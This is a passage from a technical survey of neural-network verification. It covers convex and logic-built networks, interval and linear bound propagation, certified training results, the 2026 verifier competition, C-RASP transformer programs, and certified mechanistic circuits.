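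The maximum is a different matter. Max-Cut, the graph-splitting problem from the proof about two global attention layers, reduces to it directly. Give each vertex i an input xᵢ from 0 to 1, and have the network add up

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)

over all edges. This network is convex, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every input is 0 or 1. The output there is the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and those at 1, so maximising it solves Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. A verifier can thus quickly prove that a convex network's output never falls below a limit, but it has no fast general method for proving that the output never exceeds one.

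The number of corners a verifier must check depends on the shape of the permitted region. With 30 inputs, a box has about a billion corners, but the region where the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 1 has only 60. A verifier can run a convex network at all 60 and take the largest output. Froese and colleagues similarly show that the Lipschitz constant of a convex network is easy to compute if distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all inputs.

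Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that with ordinary Euclidean distance, deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer and output weights of 1. Das and colleagues prove that, as in ReLU verification, the exponent of the running time probably has to grow with the number of inputs. They mention that an AI system independently found a proof of the same result.

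Convex scores don't make a classifier's robustness easy to check, because robustness depends on the difference between two scores, and the difference of two convex functions can have almost any shape.

On a bounded region, an input-convex network can compute the maximum of any finite list of linear formulas, and these maxima can approximate any continuous convex function. Input-convex networks cannot approximate any other function arbitrarily well, however large they are. Even N is excluded, because it is not convex: N(1) = 1 is greater than ½, the average of N(0) and N(2).

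### Networks built from logical theories

Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, proposes to guarantee logical laws by construction. The method turns each logical operation into a small differentiable unit and connects the units in the same way as the operations in a formula. For truth values x and y, with 0 for false and 1 for true, the units are

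- AND: σ(β(x + y − 1.5))
- OR: σ(β(x + y − 0.5))
- NOT: σ(β(1 − 2x))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how sharply each unit switches. Logical laws become constraints on the weights. For example, "A and B" must mean the same as "B and A", so both inputs of an AND unit need the same weight. Training then has to keep the weights within these constraints.

Nye's theorems guarantee exactness only in the limit as β grows without bound, although Nye writes that the design makes logical violations "mathematically impossible". For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the error of a single AND unit is at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), or about 0.7% when β = 10. A larger β reduces this error but makes the network more sensitive to changes in its input, which weakens the guarantee of robustness. Nye's Lipschitz bound for d layers is (β√2/4)^d, which is already about 300,000 for ten layers with β = 10.

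Truth values between 0 and 1 cause a worse problem. If an image classifier gives A a truth value of 0.6, then "A and A" should also be 0.6, but with β = 10 the AND unit returns about 0.05, and raising β pushes it further towards zero. Nye leaves connecting such networks to perception for future work, and the paper presents theorems but no experiments.

Nye acknowledges that a network built from a theory can express exactly the functions that the theory's formulas define, so these networks are "specialized reasoners" and not universal approximators. The construction also excludes full first-order logic, which can make statements about all members of an infinite set. As an example, Nye writes that a network for ordinary Boolean logic cannot learn a function that violates commutativity. This can be true only of the individual AND and OR units, because the same network can compute "A and not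 B", whose value can change when A and B are swapped.

A network that obeys every law of logic can still be hard to verify. Evaluating its formula on given truth values takes time proportional to the formula's length, but proving that the network never outputs "true" requires deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete, as Nye points out.

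## Training networks so that a fast, sound verifier succeeds

Developers can also keep an ordinary ReLU network and train it so that a fast verifier can verify its behaviour. This is possible because two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the interval analysis described earlier for software and applies it to a network, one layer at a time. For each neuron, the verifier calculates the smallest and largest possible weighted sum. To find the smallest, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower bound and each negative weight by its input's upper bound. For the largest, it does the reverse. ReLU then changes any negative bound to zero. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

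Take the network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) again, with the specification N(x) ≥ −0.5 for x from 0 to 2.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

On the full range, the lower bound is −1, so IBP can't prove the specification. That bound combines ReLU(x) = 0 with ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which would require x to be 0 and 2 at once. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives a lower bound of 0 on both halves, which proves the specification.

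The one-neuron network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives the same outputs on this range, and its output bounds are exact without a split. Its weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does its output.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum t lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron may be on or off, and we call it unstable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the bounds that a widely used method called CROWN places on such a neuron:

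λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the neuron's outputs at the two ends of its range.

In N, only the second neuron is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. Its upper line is x/2, so N(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative, and this proves the specification without a split. To bound the largest output, the verifier needs the lower line, which gives N(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1). This bound is 2 when λ = 0 and exactly 1 when λ = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN treats every slope as adjustable and improves it step by step, much as training improves weights.

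In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its linear bounds until only the inputs remain. The resulting bounds reflect how neurons depend on the same inputs, which intervals ignore. The difference grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds inside digit classifiers with intervals, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

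### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation can also be too loose. The network for the maximum of two numbers reduces to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The upper line for the unstable neuron is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. The verifier therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, even though the true maximum is 1.

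Branch and bound closes such gaps:

1. Compute bounds. If they prove the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and create two branches, one where it is on and one where it is off.
3. Compute new bounds for each branch and discard the branches where the specification now holds.
4. Split the remaining branches again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

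In the example, one split is enough. The output is x₁ if the neuron is on and x₂ if it is off, and neither exceeds 1. Each successful bound rules out violations for every activation pattern in its branch, so the verifier doesn't have to check the patterns one by one.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these methods. Each branch has a condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, that the bounds should take into account. α,β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound calculation with an adjustable weight β. This avoids solving a linear program for every branch, which would be slow, and lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of branches at once.

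### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training calculates the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog 4 points for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Over all permitted perturbations, IBP guarantees only that "dog" gets at least 2.5 and "cat" at most 3. Certified training therefore calculates the loss from a deficit of 0.5 points instead of the 3-point lead on the original picture. Adjusting the weights can remove the deficit by separating the two classes further or by narrowing the intervals.

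Mirman and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both trained networks with interval bounds in 2018. At first the intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss gives little useful guidance. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal's team dealt with this. They raised the permitted perturbation ε slowly from zero, over as many as hundreds of passes through the data, and used the loss

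κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0 along the way.

The older alternative, adversarial training, searches for a perturbation that fools the network and trains on that. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so it underestimates the loss. Interval bounds overestimate it, and *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* attributes the lower ordinary accuracy of certified networks to the excessive constraints that result. Newer methods combine the two:

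- SABR searches for a harmful perturbation and then applies IBP only to a small box around it.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an adversarial search for the rest, so that the two errors partly cancel.

These losses are unsound, since they can be lower than the true worst-case loss. That doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

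### What certified training costs

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares the main training methods on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture and careful tuning for each. Ladner and colleagues report the results in the last row of the table, which come from newer networks with that architecture. A perturbation may change each colour value in an image by up to 2 steps out of 255 in one setting and up to 8 in the other.

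| Training | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

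With ordinary training, this architecture reaches 91.3% accuracy, so certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 8 percentage points at the smaller perturbation and 34 at the larger one. The drop is smaller on handwritten digits. When each pixel may change by up to a tenth of its full range, MTL-IBP reaches 99.2% ordinary and 98.4% certified accuracy, compared with 99.5% ordinary accuracy for ordinary training.

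Adversarially trained networks can be robust despite the zeros in their certified results. At 2/255, strong attacks fail on 72.4% of the test images, more than for any certified network in the comparison. But the verifier could not certify any of the ten images that Mao and colleagues tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. A developer who wants proof rather than resistance to known attacks gives up some actual robustness at this perturbation size.

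Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. For the 2026 network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of the test images, so the share that is both correct and robust could be as high as 72.6%. A wider version of the network has a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but these results are not enough to determine whether it is.

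These percentages are not directly comparable with those for Lipschitz networks, which are certified against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length about 111/255. For perturbations up to nearly that length, the best LipNeXt model certifies fewer images than the 2026 network, but each certificate covers many perturbations that change some values by more than 2/255.

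### How much of the progress is real

At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 35.3% for plain IBP to 35.5% for the best new network. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled. They compared methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, because comparing them at a single point can favour whichever method was tuned for it. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP still gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high ordinary accuracy.

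Poor tuning had made the old methods look worse than they are. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points over the best published results. For both old methods, much of the improvement came from restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss during training, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

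The published figures are probably also too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images, which should be kept for the final measurement. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images and got worse trade-offs in every case.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

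*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that training with imprecise intervals consistently beats training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds estimate the worst case more accurately. In *CTBENCH*, however, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the final output, is worse than IBP at 8/255 but slightly better at 2/255.

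Researchers attribute the problem to how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights. Training works by small steps, so it needs a loss that changes gradually. A common version of CROWN sets the lower slope λ to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. In N, the second neuron has u = −l, exactly where the slope switches. If its bias changes from −0.99 to −1.01, the slope drops from 1 to 0, and the upper bound on the output jumps from 0.99 to 2. The interval bound is less accurate, but it is 2 in both cases and so avoids the jump.

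A bound that is loose for most networks can be tight for the network that training finds, as the one-neuron version of N illustrates. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues measure this tightness by comparing the width of the interval bounds with that of the best possible bounds, using a linear approximation of each network. Networks trained for large perturbations have much tighter intervals, which requires strong constraints on their weights. For small perturbations, the networks with the highest certified accuracy have the loosest intervals. These networks satisfy fewer constraints and rely more on branch and bound for verification.

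### Training for stable neurons

Unstable neurons cause the branching, so developers can also train the network to have fewer of them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding a penalty for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is positive if the neuron is always on or always off, and negative if it is unstable. A neuron with bounds 1 and 2 gets a penalty of about −1, and the unstable neuron in N gets 0. Training lowers the total, which pushes each neuron's bounds to the same side of zero. The verifier needed a yes-or-no variable for every unstable neuron and none for a stable one.

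Sparse weights, most of them zero, first made some previously infeasible checks feasible. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the networks reached 61% ordinary and 46% certified accuracy, well below today's results.

Certified training stabilises neurons even without a special penalty. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons after IBP training as after a strong form of adversarial training. One benchmark in the 2026 competition instead rewrites networks to make stable neurons unstable without changing any output, which makes the same specification harder to check.

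### What interval and linear bounds can express

The accuracy lost in training might come from the training methods, or it might be unavoidable for networks that a fast method can verify. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that its interval bounds on every box of inputs are within the tolerance of the function's true range. Interval analysis therefore does not rule out accurate networks in principle, but the theorem does not show that these networks are small or that training can find them.

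Intervals still can't be exact for every function. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the distance of x from zero. For x from −1 to 1, each ReLU can reach 1, so intervals give an upper bound of 2. But at least one ReLU is always 0, so the true maximum is 1. Choosing other weights cannot always remove such errors. The same three researchers proved in 2021 that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a correct specification about those points that intervals cannot prove. This is consistent with the earlier theorem because that theorem allows a small error, while some specifications allow none.

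Linear relaxation gives the right answer here because the two upper lines, (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one input. With several inputs, however, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot be exact for some simple functions, whichever ReLU network computes them. These include functions that are convex, monotone and piecewise linear. The maximum of two numbers has all three properties, and the bound of 1.5 above is a small example of the gap between the relaxed bound and the true value. Branch and bound can close this gap, but it has to check more cases.

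### What verifiers can handle now

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The following benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Specification | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Limits on the advice given | 186 of 186 |
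| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits on physical violations | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Robustness | 18 of 18 |
| Certified-training networks | not listed | Robustness | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 of 200 |

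The collision-avoidance checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a time limit of about two minutes per check. The competition also covers monotonicity and controller stability.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a verification problem is. Some problems for the large VGG-16 network allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few neurons unstable. The problems with certified-training networks are hard because the organisers chose many on which α,β-CROWN had been slow or had timed out. Restricting weights to simple values doesn't guarantee success either. For traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly −1 or 1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems, but no tool proved robustness for any of the other nine.

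Each sentence classifier receives only 30 numbers that a language model has calculated from a sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark removed the easiest problems and most of those with known counterexamples, so the tool's score of 123 out of 200 is not the share of all images it can handle. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark has so few false specifications left that it is unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly answers "holds".

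Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so only once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If tools supplied a formal proof with each "holds" answer, a small checker could catch errors in any of them. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

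Such proofs can be very large because they must cover every branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking them by merging neurons with similar ranges. This produces a smaller network, in which intervals cover everything the merged neurons could have contributed. One proof shows that the smaller network satisfies the specification, and another shows that it covers the behaviour of the original. The researchers had not yet tested how much this shrinks the proofs.

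Time and memory limit verification in practice. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. They therefore recommend training networks that can be verified quickly instead of allowing ever longer runs.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% for very wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, splitting the weights saved almost no memory. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each branch it processes.

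*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle larger networks. Even then, they mostly cannot handle language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certified bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only for individual attention layers, not for the text the model produces. In that work, CROWN gave tighter bounds than intervals on the small models but looser ones on GPT-2.

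## Networks turned into programs, and proofs built on a network's mechanism

The verifiers described so far treat trained weights as unexplained numbers, whereas a proof about ordinary software can refer to what each part of the code is for. Researchers have tried to make such proofs possible for neural networks in two ways. Some work with models that people can read as programs, and others work out how a trained network computes its answers and base a proof on that.

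### A small counting language

C-RASP is a programming language designed to capture what transformers can compute. A program reads a string and evaluates a list of rules at every position. Each rule gives either a truth value, such as whether the current symbol is an "a", or a number. The basic numerical rule, #φ, counts the positions, up to and including the current one, where the true-or-false rule φ is true. Rules can add, subtract and compare counts, and the program accepts the string if its last rule is true at the last position.

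The standard example, which Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) give in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, recognises balanced brackets. Written with round brackets, it is

```
Opened = #"("
Closed = #")"
V      = Opened < Closed
D      = (#V = 0) and (Opened = Closed)
```

V is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened. The last rule, D, requires that this has never happened and that the two totals are now equal. Here is the program's run on the string `())(`:

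| Symbol | Opened | Closed | V | #V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| ) | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
| ) | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| ( | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that nobody opened.

Transformers can follow such rules because, as described earlier, an attention head can compute the share of positions at which φ is true, and comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing two counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) explains that transformers recognise exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs if they have fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, where the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

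Some very simple tasks have no C-RASP program, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's or whether its last symbol other than e is a b. A two-state automaton can do either.

### What transformers learn at every length

Researchers conjecture that C-RASP describes what transformers learn, as well as what they can do in principle. Under this conjecture, a transformer trained on short strings handles longer ones exactly when the task has a C-RASP program.

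*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves part of this for an idealised form of training. For each n, the idealised procedure picks a transformer that has room for n tokens, matches the target on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and is nearly as simple as possible by a certain measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, every transformer picked is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and once n is large enough, each wrong one fails on some input of at most n/2 tokens and is ruled out. The theorem does not specify how large n must be, and real training uses only a sample of inputs and is not guaranteed to find the simplest fit.

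The experiments are still encouraging. Huang and colleagues studied 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise). They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none, using a version of C-RASP whose rules may also refer to nearby symbols and to repeating patterns of positions. Small transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled longer strings, of up to 150, for the 13 languages with programs but failed on them for the other four.

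Bounded parity, the set of strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them, is an awkward case. For every k it has a C-RASP program, which lists the permitted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), yet transformers fail to generalise on it even when k is 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, propose that the size of the program matters. The program for bounded parity grows in proportion to k, and their bound on the number of training strings is exponential in the program's size. The program for "more than k a's" only has to include the number k, which takes few digits, and transformers learn that set almost perfectly. This explanation is plausible, but the bound is an upper limit, so it does not prove that bounded parity needs so many examples.

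If something like the refined conjecture is right, training itself restricts the model class. The tasks that transformers reliably learn for inputs of every length would be those with short C-RASP programs, and a verifier for such programs would cover a useful share of what trained models do.

### Checking programs with a model checker

Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. The count #V becomes a running total that increases by 1 at each step where V is true. They pass the result to Kind2, a model checker, which tries to prove that a statement is true at every step of every possible run.

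One proof can cover strings of every length. For example, we can prove that every balanced string has an even number of symbols. Opened + Closed equals the number of symbols read so far, because this is true after the first symbol and each further symbol raises both sides by 1. At the end of a balanced string, Opened equals Closed, so the length is twice Opened, which is even. Model checkers search for arguments of this kind automatically.

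The specification in these experiments is usually another C-RASP program. Kind2 can check whether two programs accept the same strings, or whether one accepts only strings that the other accepts. If the property does not hold, Kind2 returns a string that one program accepts and the other rejects.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 18 small languages with a limit of 300 seconds. In one task, a random search looked for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. Kind2 checked each candidate, and every counterexample became a new example for the search to fit. This succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages, with 10 to 91 seconds of checking for each. The brackets program took 21 rounds, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 of checking. In a second task, the search looked for a program that fits labelled examples and never accepts a string that a given specification forbids. This succeeded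 for 11 languages, with 6 to 48 seconds of checking.

They also report that training transformers on similar tasks took up to 49 minutes and often produced models that failed on longer strings. This comparison overstates the search's advantage. On the language of strings that consist of an even number of a's, for instance, their transformer was right only 53% of the time at the longest lengths, but Huang and colleagues had trained transformers that generalised on the same language.

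Short programs make mistakes in a specification easier to spot. Jiang and colleagues describe one benchmark, Tomita 4, as the strings that avoid patterns such as *abab*. The program they print for it rejects strings with three *a*'s in a row and accepts *abab*. A proof that a smaller program is equivalent to the printed one would be valid, but it would not establish the property in the description.

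### Readable but undecidable

A person can understand the C-RASP program for brackets in a minute, but Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program in the language, whether it accepts at least one string. Kind2 therefore cannot give an answer on some programs, however long it runs.

Like the undecidability proof for softmax transformers, this one starts from equations in whole numbers. C-RASP rules can add counts but not multiply them, so the proof makes the string do the multiplication. The following string encodes 3 × 2 = 6 (the spaces are only for readability):

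xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The program requires that, at every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far equals the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. Together with some rules about the order of the symbols, these requirements force every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's is the product of the other two counts, even though each rule compares only sums and differences.

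A system of equations becomes several such strings joined by separators, and each letter must occur equally often in every part that uses it. The program accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether they do.

The undecidability proof needs counts nested only two deep, meaning counts of positions where some comparison of counts is true. The brackets program already nests counts this deeply in #V, so banning unusually complicated programs doesn't avoid undecidability.

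Verification is possible under a stricter limit, the positive fragment of C-RASP, where rules may compare counts only with fixed numbers, as in "at least five a's", and not with each other. Yang and colleagues show that this fragment matches transformers with fixed precision both inside and outside attention. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a program accepts any string is NP-complete. The shortest accepted string can be very long, since "exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes only a few digits to write. But Zetzsche and colleagues also prove that any program that accepts a string accepts one with a short description, such as "a, repeated 1,000,000 times", and that description can serve as the certificate.

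A program that cannot compare two counts cannot determine whether a string has more a's than b's, or check brackets nested to unlimited depth. Zetzsche and colleagues show that short descriptions also exist for programs that may compare counts but not nest them. These programs can do the first task, and the question remains decidable for them.

The NP-completeness result for programs in the positive fragment does not automatically apply to transformers, because the known method for converting a fixed-precision transformer into such a program can produce an exponentially long program. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a shorter translation exists.

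### Extracting a program from a trained network

All the programs in Jiang's experiments came from people or from a search. Verifying a trained network this way requires first turning it into a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using a language that is related to C-RASP but keeps softmax attention.

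In a transformer, the vector at each position is a sum of contributions that arrive by different paths through the layers. The first step of the method gives each path its own variable, expressed in terms of tokens and positions instead of unlabelled coordinates. This step is exact if the transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale vectors between layers, can be replaced by fixed linear operations. The resulting program can be very long because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For a model with four layers and four attention heads per layer, it had 16,201,616 lines.

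The second step removes every line whose removal hardly changes the output. Where possible, it also replaces learned matrices with named operations such as "find the positions whose symbol equals the current one". The model with 16 million lines had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Three lines were enough to reproduce its behaviour, and they compute each character's share of the string and predict the character with the largest share.

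The method found short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages on which transformers generalised to longer inputs. It found none for the three tasks and three languages on which they failed to generalise. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers that fail to generalise do not contain a simple program. They consider it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, although parts of it might be.

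Huang and colleagues count an extraction as faithful if the program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs. This standard is too weak for verification, because a proof about the program covers the network only if someone also proves that the two agree on every permitted input. Proving that may be as hard as checking the original specification. Even a 99.9% match would not be enough, since extraction discards the parts of a network that rarely affect its output, and a rare but dangerous behaviour would depend on those parts. The 16-million-line program agrees with the network on every permitted input, provided the normalisation assumption is exact, but nobody can read it.

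Developers can avoid the gap by training models that translate exactly into programs. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with transformers whose attention and internal values are discrete, so the finished model converts directly into code. Restricting models to discrete values leaves a smaller class of models.

Binarised networks apply the same idea to feedforward networks. Their weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or 1, so each neuron can be written as a logical formula. With inputs a, b and c and weights 1, 1 and −1, for example, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of "a", "b" and "not c" are true, counting 1 as true and −1 as false. In logic-gate networks, training selects one of the 16 possible two-input gates for each neuron, so the trained network is already a digital circuit. In both cases a verifier can write the network and the negated specification as one logical formula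 and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true. If there is none, the specification holds.

The translation is exact and the arithmetic involves no rounding, but finding a violation is still NP-complete, as it is for the networks built from logical formulas. The nearly binary traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition showed that such networks are not always easy to verify in practice either. A one-bit value carries much less information than an ordinary number, so a binarised network generally needs more neurons to do the same task.

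### Circuits with guarantees

A proof about a simplified model can carry over to the network even if the two don't agree exactly. If their scores never differ by more than δ, and the simplified model satisfies the specification with a margin greater than δ, then the network satisfies it too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how to certify such a δ for circuits.

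A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test this by fixing the rest of the network at constant values, often zero, and comparing the circuit's outputs with the whole network's on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead feed the same input to the whole network and the circuit, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their scores stay within δ of each other for every image in a small region around some given images. To find a small circuit, their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the proof still succeeds.

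They compared this with an otherwise identical search that checks only samples. A component is a neuron in the digit classifier and a filter (a small pattern detector) in the others.

| Images | Components, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region | Components, with proof | Seconds, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
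| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

More than half of the circuits found by sampling fail to match the network on some input close to the images where they appeared to match it. The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but they take minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

The choice of constants to replace the missing neurons' values also matters, since those neurons may never all be zero on a real input. A stricter test lets the missing neurons take any combination of values that some input in a region could produce, and only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting them to zero passed. Certified circuits pass by construction, but finding one for CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a half.

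Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than it needs to be. Suppose a network outputs the bit x₂, and a circuit computes the exclusive-or of x₂, x₁ and another copy of x₁. Removing any single component changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not, because they cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions on the two regions that ensure faithfulness is preserved in this way.

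The method provides an explanation that people can rely on near the chosen images, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to verify the network. The verifier has to analyse the network and the circuit together, so size limits it even more than when it verifies the network alone.

Networks with fewer connections should have smaller circuits. In 2025 OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. On simple tasks, their circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. Making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but weaker models. Larger models improved this trade-off, although OpenAI had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI found these circuits by pruning and testing, so they lack the kind of guarantee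 that Hadad and colleagues provide.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about the network itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no feedforward layers, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

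In all the models, the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by one, its attention score rises by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4. For the input 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s together.

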